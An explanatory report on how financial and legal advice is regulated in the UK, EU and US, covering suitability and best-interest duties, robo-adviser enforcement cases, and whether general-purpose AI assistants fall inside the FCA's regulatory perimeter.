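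Then the adviser matches investments to the client. Under the UK rules, an investment must pass three tests: it meets the client's objectives and risk tolerance, the client can afford the possible losses, and the client has the experience and knowledge to understand the risks. For a rich and experienced client, a fund may pass the second and third tests but fail the first, for example if she wants a steady income and the fund pays none. If no investment passes all three, the firm must not recommend anything.

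The firm also has to assess whether an equivalent investment could meet the client's needs, taking cost and complexity into account. If the client would have to sell one investment to buy another, the firm must be able to show that the benefits of switching exceed the costs. Westpac's callers skipped this check, mentioning neither exit fees nor the insurance members might lose with their old accounts.

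Under MiFID II, the main EU investment law, which ESMA reproduces in its online rulebook, the adviser must give the client a written report before the client buys, setting out the advice and how it fits the client's preferences and objectives. If a sale by phone makes this impossible, the report can follow immediately afterwards, provided the client agrees and had the option to wait. In the UK, the report must also cover the client's knowledge, attitude to risk and capacity for loss. Advice not to buy also requires a report, according to another ESMA answer, in Better Regulation's *Shall a suitability report be provided to the client*.

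The report also serves as a record, which matters if the client complains years later. FINRA's looser suitability rule does not generally require brokers to document each recommendation, but a broker who decides that a listed fact is irrelevant has to record why. FINRA also warns that documenting bad advice does not make it acceptable.

Clients' circumstances change, so a UK firm that offers periodic assessments must review its recommendations at least once a year, and more often for riskier clients and products. A firm that gives one-off advice must state in its report whether the client is likely to need a review.

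All this takes a professional's time, which somebody has to pay for. Only 9% of UK consumers use traditional advice, according to *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026). Software can do some of the work, though the firm remains fully responsible for it, and the UK has created a lighter service called targeted support. The rule against recommending without enough facts prevents badly informed recommendations, but it can also leave a person with no advice, and they may go on doing something expensive.

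### The American and European standards compared

FINRA's *2111. Suitability* divides the broker's duty into three parts. The recommendation must be suitable for at least some investors, which rules out products that nobody should buy. It must also be suitable for this customer. Finally, a series of recommendations must not be excessive when taken together. The third part covers a broker who moves a customer from one decent fund to another every few weeks, so that each trade looks reasonable but the commissions use up the customer's money.

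In 2020 FINRA amended its suitability rule so that it no longer applies where the SEC's Regulation Best Interest does. The SEC regulation now governs brokers' recommendations to retail customers, meaning people who use them for personal, family or household purposes. It kept the suitability rule's three parts and raised the standard. *Regulation best interest*, in the eCFR, requires a broker to act in the customer's best interest at the time of the recommendation, without putting the broker's own interest first. To meet this standard, the broker must disclose fees and conflicts of interest, take reasonable care, address the conflicts and run a system for complying with the regulation. The regulation bans some conflicts outright, including sales contests based on selling specific securities within a limited period.

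Investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, meaning they must act with care and loyalty in the client's interest. According to the SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), an adviser must adopt the client's goals and serve the client's best interest at all times. The adviser must also remove conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent.

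| Standard | Who owes it | What the recommendation must be | Cost and alternatives | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 2111 | Brokers, where Regulation Best Interest does not apply | Suitable for the customer | Not listed as factors in choosing a product | No general duty |
| Regulation Best Interest | Brokers advising retail customers | In the customer's best interest at the time | Broker must weigh cost and should consider reasonably available alternatives | Only if the broker agrees to monitor the account |
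| Fiduciary duty | Investment advisers, to all clients | In the client's best interest at all times | In the SEC staff's view, much the same as for brokers | Duty covers the whole relationship |
| MiFID II and UK rules | Firms that advise on investments or manage portfolios | Suitable for the client's objectives, finances and knowledge | Firm must assess equivalent products, considering cost and complexity | At least yearly, if the firm offers periodic assessments |

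Sidley's *SEC Publishes Additional Interpretive Guidance on Reg BI and Investment Adviser Standard* (2023) highlights the SEC staff's view that the two US best-interest standards, one for brokers and one for investment advisers, generally produce "substantially similar" results for retail investors. The standards differ most after a recommendation has been made. A broker who recommends a fund has no duty under Reg BI to check on it again unless they have agreed to monitor the account, whereas an adviser's duty continues as long as the relationship does.

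### What a client can and cannot waive

Under FINRA's rule, a broker "cannot disclaim any responsibilities under the suitability rule". Sidley reports that the duty of care also cannot be waived or transferred when a broker or adviser makes recommendations. Morgan Lewis' *SEC Proposes Interpretation of Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* quotes the SEC's 2018 proposal, under which an adviser "cannot disclose or negotiate away, and the investor cannot waive" the fiduciary duty. The UK rules forbid firms to create "ambiguity or confusion" about their responsibilities. A firm that recommended a fund and then added "this is not advice" would have trouble complying.

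Clients can still agree to a smaller service. They can hire an adviser for a single question, do without monitoring, or accept a conflict of interest after full disclosure. These agreements narrow what the adviser has to do, but the adviser must still take care in doing it. Clauses that limit what a client can claim afterwards raise different issues.

Warnings have a larger role when the client chooses a product without a recommendation from the firm. EU and UK firms then often have to apply only the appropriateness test, which checks whether the client has the knowledge and experience to understand the risks. ESMA's *MiFID II supervisory briefing on appropriateness* (2019) explains that this test, unlike suitability, does not specifically require firms to assess the client's finances or objectives. A client who fails the test or will not answer the questions gets a standard warning. The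 firm may then let the client go ahead, and in the UK it must keep a record of doing so.

For simpler products, such as listed shares and most ordinary retail funds, a firm can skip even this test if the client initiates the order and the firm only carries it out. The firm must warn the client that it is not checking whether the product is appropriate and that the client therefore lacks the protection of those rules.

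So European law lets a warning replace a check, but only where nobody has recommended a product to the client. A firm cannot make a recommendation to a client who refuses to describe their finances, even if the client accepts a warning. A chatbot that puts a disclaimer under a tailored answer combines a recommendation with a warning, which these rules keep separate.

### A worked example

A 61-year-old man plans to retire in three years. He has £40,000 in cash and owes £12,000 on credit cards at 24% interest. He asks an adviser about a fund that holds shares in companies around the world.

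The adviser replies that shares have usually earned more than cash over long periods. This is true, and FINRA classes historic differences in the returns of shares, bonds and cash as general information, so a broker could say this to anyone. Then the adviser adds, "So your £40,000 would do better in this fund." That is a personal recommendation under the UK test, because it concerns a particular investment and presents it as right for him. It rests only on the general statement about shares, which has nothing to do with his debt or his retirement.

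The debt costs him £2,880 a year if he pays only the interest. If the fund returns 6% a year, £12,000 would earn £720, so he would be £2,160 worse off each year he kept that money in the fund instead of paying off the cards. Even if he invested the whole £40,000, the return of £2,400 would not cover the card interest. The fund's return is also uncertain, unlike the saving from clearing the cards.

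If the market instead fell by 30%, his £40,000 in the fund would shrink to £28,000, and he would still owe £12,000. At 6% a year, it would take a little over six years for the fund to get back to £40,000. By then he would have been retired for about three years.

He may have owned share funds for decades without worrying during any crash, and his knowledge and appetite for risk might both be fine. He would then pass an appropriateness test, or a questionnaire that covered only those two subjects. The recommendation is still unsuitable because of his finances, which is why the list of facts to collect has to include what he owes.

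A competent adviser would tell him to pay off the cards first, which leaves £28,000. Whether any of that belongs in the share fund depends on facts the adviser does not have yet. If a secure pension will cover his bills and he does not expect to touch the money until he is 75, his time horizon is much longer than three years, and the fund could suit part of the money. If the £28,000 has to cover his rent and food from 64 until his state pension starts, it should stay in cash. His age and retirement date are not enough to decide this, although an assistant might well treat them as sufficient.

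Most of the benefit here comes from advice that would be the same for almost anyone with this debt. Following the FCA's public guidance to pay off short-term debt before investing would save him £2,880 a year. An adviser who doesn't have the facts to recommend the fund can and should still give him that guidance. Advice on the £28,000 does need tailoring, so the adviser has to ask more questions before recommending anything.

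### Suitable but expensive

Suppose the pension turns out to be secure, and the adviser concludes that a global share fund is suitable for the £28,000. Two such funds track the same index. One charges 0.2% a year and the other 1.5%, and the adviser's firm earns more from the second.

The main criticism of suitability is that it would allow either fund. A product can fit the client's goals, finances and tolerance for loss and still be merely adequate, or needlessly expensive. In the first year, the charges on £28,000 would be about £56 for the cheap fund and £420 for the expensive one. If the shares returned 6% a year before charges, he would have roughly £5,700 less after ten years in the expensive fund, for no added benefit.

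The wording of the US rules supports the criticism. FINRA's suitability rule requires a broker to understand an investment's "potential risks and rewards", while Regulation Best Interest says "potential risks, rewards, and costs". Defenders of best-interest rules base much of their reply on that added word. According to the SEC's staff, a broker must always consider cost, though the cheapest product is not automatically the right one. The staff also want brokers to compare reasonably available alternatives from the start, not after they have made up their minds. Comparing only share classes of one fund would probably not be enough. Under these rules, an adviser who picked the 1.5% fund would need a reason connected with the client, and it is hard to think of one when both funds track the same index.

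The criticism is weaker against the current European rules. They still use the word "suitability", but UK firms already have to assess equivalent products, taking cost into account.

The reply is weaker when the broker's firm does not sell the cheap fund. The SEC tells brokers in its guide to consider the alternatives that their own firm offers, so a broker whose firm sells only the 1.5% fund need not compare it with a competitor's. InvestmentNews' *SEC drops final Reg BI staff bulletin, covering duty of care* reports that, according to SEC staff, a professional who finds that nothing on a limited menu is in the investor's best interest must not recommend any of it. This safeguard relies on brokers to reject their own firm's products even when doing so loses them money.

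The best use of the first £12,000 for the man with the card debt was to pay off the debt, which was not one of the products a broker offered. The broker would have had to ask what he owed to find this out, because even a careful comparison of funds would not have shown it.

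## Robo-advisers inside the rules, general chatbots outside them

Robo-advisers are licensed services that use software to recommend or manage investments, usually after an online questionnaire. A broker who never asks what a client owes can recommend a fund the client should not buy, and software that leaves out the question can make the same mistake with a hundred thousand clients at once. Robo-advisers have had to deal with this problem since they began selling to the public around 2010.

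Regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to robo-advisers. A robo-adviser owes its clients the same duties as a human adviser, and regulators have explained how software can meet them. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which brought the Westpac case, published a guide to digital advice in 2016. SEC staff issued guidance in February 2017, and ESMA covers automated advice in its suitability guidelines, revised in 2022. Much of this guidance deals with things a competent human adviser would do without being told, such as noticing that a client looks puzzled.

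### The questionnaire

Often a client answers a dozen or so multiple-choice questions and never talks to anyone. SEC staff had seen services that based their advice mainly or entirely on those answers, some with no way for the client to add context. The staff wanted firms to consider whether the questions gather enough information to support a recommendation, and whether clients understand them. Pop-up explanations or examples can help when there is no adviser to rephrase a question. Under ESMA's similar guidelines, firms should also consider whether a client who gets stuck can reach a person.

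ESMA is wary of letting clients assess themselves. Someone may tick "I understand investment risk" only to reach the next screen. Firms should instead ask which products a client has used, or describe a situation and see how the client responds.

Clients also give contradictory answers. Suppose a client wants the money back in two years, picks "maximum growth" as her goal, and says she would sell if her investments fell by 10%. SEC staff suggested that the questionnaire could alert her that her answers seem inconsistent and let her reconsider, or that the system could flag her file for an employee to follow up. The alert is cheaper, but she may change her answers just to make it go away. ESMA warns that a firm may also prompt clients to update their profiles so that an unsuitable product looks suitable.

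A questionnaire should also stop some people from continuing. Most robo-advisers cover a narrow range of decisions, and ASIC expects them to filter out clients who need something else. One early question about card debt would be enough to identify the 61-year-old with £12,000 on credit cards, who should then see a message to pay off the cards first. This is commercially difficult because a service that charges a percentage of the money it manages earns nothing from clients it turns away.

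Automated services did not always meet these expectations. In 2018 the FCA reviewed ten of them, including seven that managed portfolios online. It found that many of the seven did not properly assess clients' knowledge and experience, their objectives or how much they could afford to lose.

### From a risk score to a portfolio

The software converts the answers into a score, which it uses to pick one of a few model portfolios (ready-made mixes of shares, bonds and cash). The way it combines the answers can affect the choice of portfolio more than the answers do.

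A service might score willingness to take risk and capacity for loss from 0 to 10, then put 10% of a client's money into shares for each point of the final score. The 61-year-old gets 8 for willingness because he has sat calmly through several crashes, but 2 for capacity because he retires in three years and has debts. If the service averages the two, his score is 5 and £20,000 of his £40,000 goes into shares. If it uses the lower score, only £8,000 does. A 30% fall in share prices would cost him £6,000 in the first case and £2,400 in the second. Averaging lets his high willingness offset his low capacity, which is hard to reconcile with a suitability duty that treats capacity for loss as a separate test. Under either method, the service wouldn't advise him to pay off his credit cards, because every model portfolio consists of investments.

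SEC staff wanted robo-advisers to tell clients, before they sign up, that an algorithm manages the account, what assumptions it relies on, how it uses their answers, and how far humans are involved. A robo-adviser should not imply that its service covers more than it does, for instance by calling it a full financial plan when it ignores the client's debts and taxes.

Some services let clients choose a different portfolio from the one recommended. A human adviser could object to that choice. The staff suggested that a robo-adviser at least explain why the recommended portfolio may fit better, and warn clients when their choice seems inconsistent with the answers they gave.

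### Rebalancing and monitoring

Market movements gradually shift a portfolio away from its intended mix. A £10,000 portfolio might start with £6,000 in shares and £4,000 in bonds. If the shares rise by 20% and the bonds stay flat, the shares are worth £7,200 out of £11,200, or 64%. To get back to 60%, the software sells £480 of shares and buys bonds. This keeps the risk close to the level the client agreed to. However, the software follows the same rule in a crash, buying shares as they fall, and it may trade more often than the client expects. SEC staff wanted firms to disclose both possibilities, along with any circumstances in which humans would override the algorithm.

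Rebalancing is only useful if the client's original score is still right. If he loses his job, the software will keep restoring a mix that no longer suits him. SEC staff and ESMA both expect firms to tell clients how and when to update their information, but clients still have to remember to do it.

The algorithm also needs checking, because one coding error can produce the same bad advice for everybody who gives a certain answer. ESMA expects firms to document the algorithm's purpose and decision rules, record tests and fixes, and control who can change it. A firm that discovers an error likely to produce unsuitable advice may have to suspend the service. ASIC wants firms to have a suitably qualified person review samples of the advice, and to be able to reconstruct changes to their algorithms over seven years. Both regulators expect firms to employ people who understand the logic behind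 the recommendations, even if the firms bought the software from someone else.

A fixed questionnaire suits this kind of testing. Ten questions with four options each have 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sets of answers, and a firm can run all of them overnight to see which portfolio each one produces. A general-purpose assistant accepts any sentence a user can type, and may answer the same sentence differently on two occasions, so a tester can sample its behaviour but cannot test every case. A regulator therefore could not simply apply the robo-adviser rules to ChatGPT. The sampling of finished advice that ASIC describes would transfer much better than the exhaustive tests.

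### Wealthfront, Schwab and what regulators punished

In December 2018 the SEC brought its first cases against robo-advisers. Wealthfront, which managed more than $11 billion, offered a service that sold investments at a loss to reduce clients' tax bills. Under US tax rules, the loss cannot be deducted right away if the investor buys back the same or a nearly identical investment within 30 days, which is called a wash sale. Wealthfront told clients it would monitor their accounts for trades that might trigger wash sales. According to the SEC, it did not do so for more than three years, and wash sales occurred in at least 31% of the accounts using the service. The firm paid a $250,000 penalty, which also covered its reposting of client testimonials and undisclosed payments to bloggers for referrals. It neither admitted nor denied the findings.

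The Schwab case involved far more money. Schwab advertised its robo-adviser as having no advisory fee, and its model portfolios held between 6% and 29.4% of a client's money in cash. Schwab placed that cash with its own bank, lent it out and kept the difference between what it earned on the loans and the interest it paid clients. From 2015 to 2018 it told clients that it had set the cash levels through a disciplined method of seeking the best returns. The SEC found that Schwab's own data showed the cash would leave clients with less money under most market conditions, for the same amount of risk. In June 2022 three Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million, made up of a $135 million penalty and about $52 million in repaid profits and interest. They too neither admitted nor denied the findings.

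For a client with $50,000, the cash holding would be between $3,000 and $14,700. If the rest of the portfolio earned five percentage points more than the cash, the holding would cost the client between $150 and $735 a year. Some competitors charged an open fee of 0.25%, which would have been $125.

Both cases concerned false or misleading statements. The SEC did not accuse either firm of scoring clients wrongly or putting a cautious person in a risky portfolio. Misstatements are much easier to prove, because an investigator can compare what a firm told everyone with what its software did. Proving that advice was unsuitable would require going through the clients' circumstances, and many clients with a bad portfolio never find out. The cases are therefore good evidence that regulators can act against false claims by automated advisers, but weak evidence about the quality of automated advice.

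In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule requiring brokers and advisers that use predictive technology to interact with investors to eliminate or neutralise, not just disclose, conflicts of interest that put the firm ahead of the client. Schwab's cash arrangement might have broken that rule no matter how clearly Schwab explained it. Industry critics argued that the proposal defined the technology so broadly that it could cover a spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

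US enforcement over AI claims has continued to resemble the Wealthfront case. In March 2024 the SEC fined two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. In Europe, ESMA reminded firms in May 2024 that they remain responsible for what their AI tools tell clients. In Australia, ASIC reported in October 2024 that nearly half of the 23 licensed firms it reviewed in banking, credit, insurance and financial advice had no policy that considered bias or fairness to consumers. All of these actions concerned firms that regulators already supervised.

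### Why a general-purpose assistant mostly escapes

Whether a provider has to follow these rules depends on the regulatory perimeter, the boundary between activities that need a financial regulator's authorisation and those that do not. In its perimeter report of March 2026, the FCA said that people who use general-purpose assistants "aren't receiving regulated advice", because ChatGPT, Claude and similar tools are not set up to help people with financial decisions. These users therefore have no protection from the Financial Ombudsman Service or the compensation scheme. An AI model deployed specifically to give financial advice, however, probably falls inside the perimeter.

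This makes the provider's purpose decisive. Suppose a bank's advice app, built on an OpenAI model, recommends that a customer put £14,000 into a particular fund. The bank would need authorisation, a record of the customer's circumstances and a report explaining why the fund suits him. If he types the same facts into ChatGPT and gets an identical answer from the same model, the FCA's position is that none of these requirements apply.

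Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, disputes that position, which he says "deserves serious scrutiny". For his test, he asked a selection of widely available AI models for specific financial advice. He also writes of "genuine legal complications".

The wording of the law gives his objection considerable support. A provider can make a personal recommendation without knowing anything about the client, and FCA guidance includes interactive software among the ways to give advice. OpenAI's lack of authorisation makes its position worse in one respect, because the UK applies a broader test of advice to unauthorised firms.

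But most answers from assistants would fall outside the rules, because UK law on investment advice covers only recommendations of particular investments, and most answers about money don't make one. *AI Financial Advice* suggests this too, since only a small share of the answers it studied named Vanguard or iShares, and naming them is not always recommending them. Telling the woman with £20,000 to keep her flat deposit in savings is generic advice in law, so the suitability duty does not apply, even if the advice is bad.

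The other reason is a narrow test of what counts as a business. An unauthorised adviser breaks the law only by advising "by way of business". For investment advice, a Treasury order of 2001 says that the person must carry on the business of advising or of similar investment activities, so an occasional paid recommendation is not enough. This test is probably the best legal basis for the FCA's emphasis on purpose. A company whose product writes code, translates letters and sometimes picks a fund can argue that advice is not its business. That argument gets weaker as more people use the product for their finances, and weaker still if the company advertises that use or takes payment for referrals.

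The disagreement may come partly from two meanings of "regulated advice". It can mean advice from an authorised firm, with all the protections that follow. In that sense the FCA is right, since OpenAI is not authorised to give it and a user has nobody to complain to. It can also mean advice that a provider needs authorisation to give. An unlicensed human adviser who gave such advice would be committing an offence, and the client would still be unable to take the case to the Ombudsman. So the lack of protection, which the FCA stresses, does not by itself answer Fatchett.

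Other statements from and about the FCA leave some room for Fatchett's reading. Insurance Journal's (2026) report on the Mills Review explained that only authorised businesses can give financial advice, so AI "should not offer more than generic financial guidance". According to Insurance Post's *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT*, the FCA's David Geale told members of the House of Lords that AI companies are outside the perimeter "as things stand", but that it "starts to get blurry" when people use the tools for a recommendation. One peer pointed out that ChatGPT was taking over some of the work of price comparison websites, which the FCA does regulate.

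If a court sided with Fatchett, providers would have to get authorisation or stop recommending particular investments to people in the UK. Users would lose less under the second option than it might seem, because an assistant could still explain how pensions work, tell someone to clear an expensive debt, and say that a broad share fund suits money they will not need for fifteen years. It could not name a particular fund. But a cautious company might block far more than the law required, which would hurt people who have no other adviser.

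In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act covers people who are in the business of advising others about securities and are paid for it. The provider of a general-purpose chatbot can argue that it isn't in that business and that its subscribers aren't paying for that advice. The Act's exclusion for publishers looks less helpful, because a chatbot that asks about your savings is more like Lowe's hotline than his newsletter. In Europe, ESMA warned retail investors in March 2025 about relying on public AI tools, which generally aren't supervised as licensed advisers are.

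### The Mills Review

*AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, which the FCA published on 6 July 2026, is the fullest official account of this gap. The FCA Board had asked Sheldon Mills to look ahead to 2030. His evidence included 140 written submissions, a survey of more than 5,000 consumers, focus groups and a comparison with other countries. His recommendations do not bind the FCA.

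Mills arranges uses of AI in stages, according to what the human still has to do. He assesses how well the regulatory perimeter and the line between advice and guidance work at each stage.

| Role of the person | What the AI does | Regulatory perimeter | Line between advice and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Serves as a tool | Works | Clear |
| Collaborator | Works alongside the person | More complex | Clear |
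| Consultant | Recommends, and the person decides | Pressure begins | More complex |
| Approver | Prepares actions for the person to authorise | Under pressure | Under pressure |
| Observer | Acts within set limits | May no longer match the market | Firms may exploit the gap |

The third row already describes ordinary use, since most people who use AI for their finances have it suggest what they should do. Mills writes that existing rules work effectively up to and including this stage. That claim is more convincing for the firms the FCA supervises than for chatbots, where he himself says the pressure starts.

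Mills worries most about influence from outside the regulatory perimeter. An assistant can determine which products a person hears about, and in what order, without clearly doing anything that needs authorisation. The protections apply to the firm that sells the product, even though that firm may have had little to do with the choice. Consumer protection law might help in some cases, but Mills notes that it may need reform, citing the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales.

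Another worry is fairness between competitors. Regulated firms told the review that they cannot offer the personalised help that chatbots give freely. A bank with twenty years of a customer's records may have to answer in generalities, while ChatGPT can recommend a fund based on three sentences the customer typed. Maria Fritzsche, of the wealth managers' trade body PIMFA, welcomed the attention to a "level playing field" in International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*. Her members have an obvious interest in that argument, but it is sound, because the advisers with the fewest duties currently have the most freedom. Levelling the rules could mean adding duties for chatbots or removing restrictions on firms, which would affect consumers very differently.

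Mills also looks at how AI companies might make money. Subscriptions, referral fees and paid placement could all give a provider reasons to favour one product over another. Schwab, for example, had to disclose how it earned money from clients' cash, and got into trouble when its explanation was misleading. Financial regulation would not require that disclosure from the provider of a chatbot outside the perimeter, though general consumer law would still forbid the provider to mislead people. This is mostly a forecast so far, because the review had not observed technology firms trying to make financial services a core business.

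His first recommendation is that the FCA consider reviewing the scale and effects of general-purpose assistants within three to six months. The review would cover savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt. It would also address the legal questions Fatchett raises, including how the advice boundary works in a conversation and how the business test applies to a general-purpose tool. Afterwards, the FCA could amend its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter, or make no change.

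Under the Designated Activities Regime, the Treasury can let the FCA regulate a specific activity without requiring every provider to be authorised. Chatbot companies might then have a short list of duties, such as disclosing payments from product providers. Mills also suggests that the FCA seek direct powers under this regime and under the consumer law that the competition authority now enforces.

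### Targeted support, the middle category

Since April 2026, authorised UK firms have been able to offer targeted support, which falls between guidance and individual advice. To help people make decisions about pensions and investments, a firm makes a recommendation designed for a group with common characteristics. The government created targeted support because only about 9% of consumers pay for individual advice.

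Suppose a bank defines a group of customers who have more than six months' spending in cash, no expensive debts and no need for the money within five years. It works out in advance that most people in this position would do better with some of the money in a diversified share fund. The bank can suggest the fund to the man with £20,000, no debts and a fifteen-year horizon, because he belongs to that group. The woman who owes £3,000 on a card and wants to buy a flat in eighteen months falls outside it, so the bank would have to suggest something else to her or nothing at all. The bank can tell the two apart by asking a few questions, which costs far less than a full suitability assessment.

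The method works poorly for people whose right answer depends on a detail outside the group's definition. Whether the 61-year-old should put the £28,000 left after his debts into shares, for example, depends on his pension and on when he will need the money. The bank could define narrower and narrower groups to cover such details, but each group needs its own justification, and at some point individual advice would be simpler.

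Mills recognises that general-purpose assistants can already go further than targeted support because they can respond to everything a person tells them. He thinks this could help people whom neither advisers nor banks reach. If AI becomes more capable and makes fewer errors, he wants the FCA to reconsider whether regulated firms could also use it for more individual recommendations. This is the more attractive way to let firms and general-purpose assistants compete on equal terms, since customers would get individual help from a firm that is accountable for it.

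That would require firms to show how their AI reached a recommendation. Greg Davies of Oxford Risk, which sells behavioural finance tools to advisers, told International Adviser that AI improves outcomes only with a "genuine understanding of the client". He wants firms to have suitability logic that an auditor can check. Robo-advisers have such logic almost by design, because their decision rules fit on a few pages. Language models do not have it, but a firm could use one to talk with the client and have fixed rules choose the product.

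### The FCA's request for disclaimers

The FCA had been moving towards clearer communication for some time before Mills reported. Its perimeter report of March 2026 focused on consumer understanding and did not list general-purpose AI among the areas where the law needs to change. Minutes published by HM Treasury (2026) record that on 30 April the minister responsible for the sector and the FCA's chief executive agreed to work together to understand AI's effect on the perimeter, but they record no decision to move it.

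The FCA sent its most direct message to AI companies three months after the review, in a speech on 19 October by Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer. In *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026), she told the companies behind general-purpose tools that AI could widen access to financial help but also blur the line between regulated and unregulated activity. She then called on providers to help consumers understand the limits of AI-generated financial information and advice through "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers", as Grice (2026) reports in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*.

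This was a request. The FCA says it does not regulate these companies, so it could hardly have ordered them to act. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA set no deadline and was building six of Mills's seven recommendations into its current work. Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026), a trade press account of the speech, quotes Rusu saying the answer was "not simply to expand our remit" but to make the existing boundary clear.

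The three adjectives describe the disclaimers' tone but not their content, which matters a great deal. A warning about errors would not correct the mistaken belief about compensation that the FCA's July survey found among young investors. A disclaimer aimed at that mistake might read, "If you lose money by following this answer, you cannot take a complaint about it to the Financial Ombudsman Service." It would not make the answer any more suitable. It would be most useful beside an answer about investing, where people might act on the answer, and would only annoy people beside a recipe.

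"Consistent" may be the most valuable of Rusu's three words. If one assistant gives a prominent warning about recourse and another gives none, users could reasonably conclude that the second is safer or regulated. A company that adds the warning alone may also lose customers to one that doesn't. A shared standard would solve both problems, but without legal powers the FCA has to rely on companies agreeing to it.

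Three days later, the FCA's head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, ruled out asking for new legislation on AI despite the risks. Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) quotes the FCA calling this "the appropriate proportionate response". Waiting has some merit, because the FCA does not yet have good evidence of how often people lose money by following a chatbot, and a rule written for the products of 2026 could be out of date before it took effect. But these losses are hard to see. Someone with an unsuitable fund may blame the market, and the Ombudsman's complaint figures, where such problems would normally appear, exclude complaints it has no power to take.

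The FCA plans no extra AI regulations for the firms it does supervise and relies on existing duties. Firms must meet customers' needs and provide fair value, and senior managers answer personally for their areas. On the day of Rusu's speech, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision and testing programmes. The examples add no requirements and cover matters such as testing results across different groups of customers. EconoTimes reports that firms remain responsible for AI they buy from others. According to Grice, Rusu criticised firms for tools that exclude vulnerable customers, serve no defined need or do less than claimed.

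On 24 November the FCA followed with a statement on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks for a customer. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* that the FCA warned that firms must communicate transparently. A bank whose agent moves a customer's savings must therefore meet the FCA's expectations, and the customer can complain. Mills's timetable for a review of the assistants outside the perimeter runs until 6 January 2027.

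## Licensing rules for legal and medical advice

Financial regulators control both who may give advice and how an adviser reaches it. The rules for law and medicine mainly control who may give it. Someone without a licence who gives a tenant correct legal advice may still commit unauthorised practice, which means doing work that the law reserves for licensed professionals. A lawyer who gives the tenant bad advice does not commit unauthorised practice, though the tenant could sue for negligence or complain to the licensing body.

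Licensing rules are therefore harder for software to satisfy than a suitability duty. A robo-adviser can meet that duty by asking better questions and matching products more carefully, but giving better advice does not license a chatbot to practise law. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, the insurer Nippon Life (2026) points out that ChatGPT scored 297 on the Uniform Bar Examination, which most US states use to test new lawyers, and that no state has admitted it to practise. Admission also requires legal education and a character check, and it gives the courts a person they can discipline.

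### What counts as practising law

Each US state defines the practice of law for itself. A common test is whether someone applies the law to a particular person's facts. In New York, the practice of law includes legal advice and opinions "directed to particular clients", according to the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit in *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025). Telling a tenant how long landlords have to return a deposit is general information, but telling her that her own landlord has missed the deadline and that she should sue is legal advice.

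Even limited help can count as unauthorised practice. The Second Circuit cites a case in which a New York court held that a paralegal had engaged in it by using "independent judgment" to help a client fill in a form without a lawyer's supervision. Illinois has a broader definition, quoted in Nippon Life's complaint, that covers preparing court papers and, in general, "all advice to clients" on legal matters. People may represent themselves, so the rules apply to whoever helps them.

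England and Wales are much more permissive. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves a short list of activities, such as conducting someone's litigation, which does not include ordinary legal advice. With a few exceptions, such as immigration advice, anyone may give legal advice, including to the tenant whose landlord is claiming the whole deposit, as long as they do not pretend to be a solicitor. The same person would need the FCA's authorisation to recommend particular funds to her for a living. No licensing rule therefore forbids the advice that most British people get when they ask ChatGPT about a dispute, and the hard cases arise in the United States.

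### Books, forms and software

American law lets people publish legal advice for the general public. In 1967 New York's highest court overturned the conviction of Norman Dacey, a non-lawyer whose best-selling book explained how to avoid probate. Bloomberg Government reports that the court ruled on free speech grounds, and that websites preparing legal documents have since fought off similar claims. In 2014 the South Carolina Supreme Court cleared LegalZoom because helping customers fill in forms with their own answers was not legal advice.

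The LegalZoom decision helps chatbots less than it appears to. With a form-filling program, the user names who should inherit the house and the program copies that name into a will. A chatbot that tells a man with children from two marriages to use a trust is choosing the legal solution for him, which is what people pay lawyers to do.

Texas has gone further and made a disclaimer part of its test for unauthorised practice of law. In 1999 a federal judge there held that selling Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that produced wills and contracts from a questionnaire, was unauthorised practice. The legislature changed the law within months, and Texas now exempts books, forms and software that clearly and conspicuously state that they are "not a substitute for the advice of an attorney". A chatbot is software, but the legislature had form-filling programs in mind, so a court might not extend the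 exemption to open-ended conversation.

North Carolina goes further with a 2016 law that requires a lawyer to review every blank template that a document website uses. The provider must tell customers that the forms do not replace a lawyer, and it may not disclaim liability or limit what customers can recover. AI companies tend to combine the notice that this law requires with the kind of liability clause that it bans. A chatbot provider could easily give the notice and could choose to drop the clause, but it could not have a lawyer review the templates, because a chatbot has none.

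### Upsolve v. James

The main recent challenge to these rules concerns human advisers rather than software. Debt-collection cases make up about a quarter of all lawsuits in New York's state courts. In 70% to 90% of them the defendant never responds, so the creditor wins by default and no judge examines the claim, even if the defendant owes nothing. New York offers a one-page form for responding, but its boxes include terms like "laches", which means an unreasonable delay in bringing a claim.

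Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train volunteers to tell defendants in debt cases whether to respond and which boxes to tick. One volunteer was John Udo-Okon, a pastor in the South Bronx whose parishioners often ask him about such cases. Both sides agreed that giving this advice would be unauthorised practice of law. Upsolve argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech prevented New York from forbidding it.

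The outcome depended on how closely the courts examined the law. Few laws survive strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. A trial judge applied strict scrutiny in 2022 and stopped New York from enforcing its rules against Upsolve.

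The Second Circuit reversed that decision in September 2025. It agreed that legal advice is speech but held that the rules are content-neutral. They apply equally to people who advise creditors and people who advise debtors, and anyone may still discuss the law in public. The court sent the case back for a decision under intermediate scrutiny.

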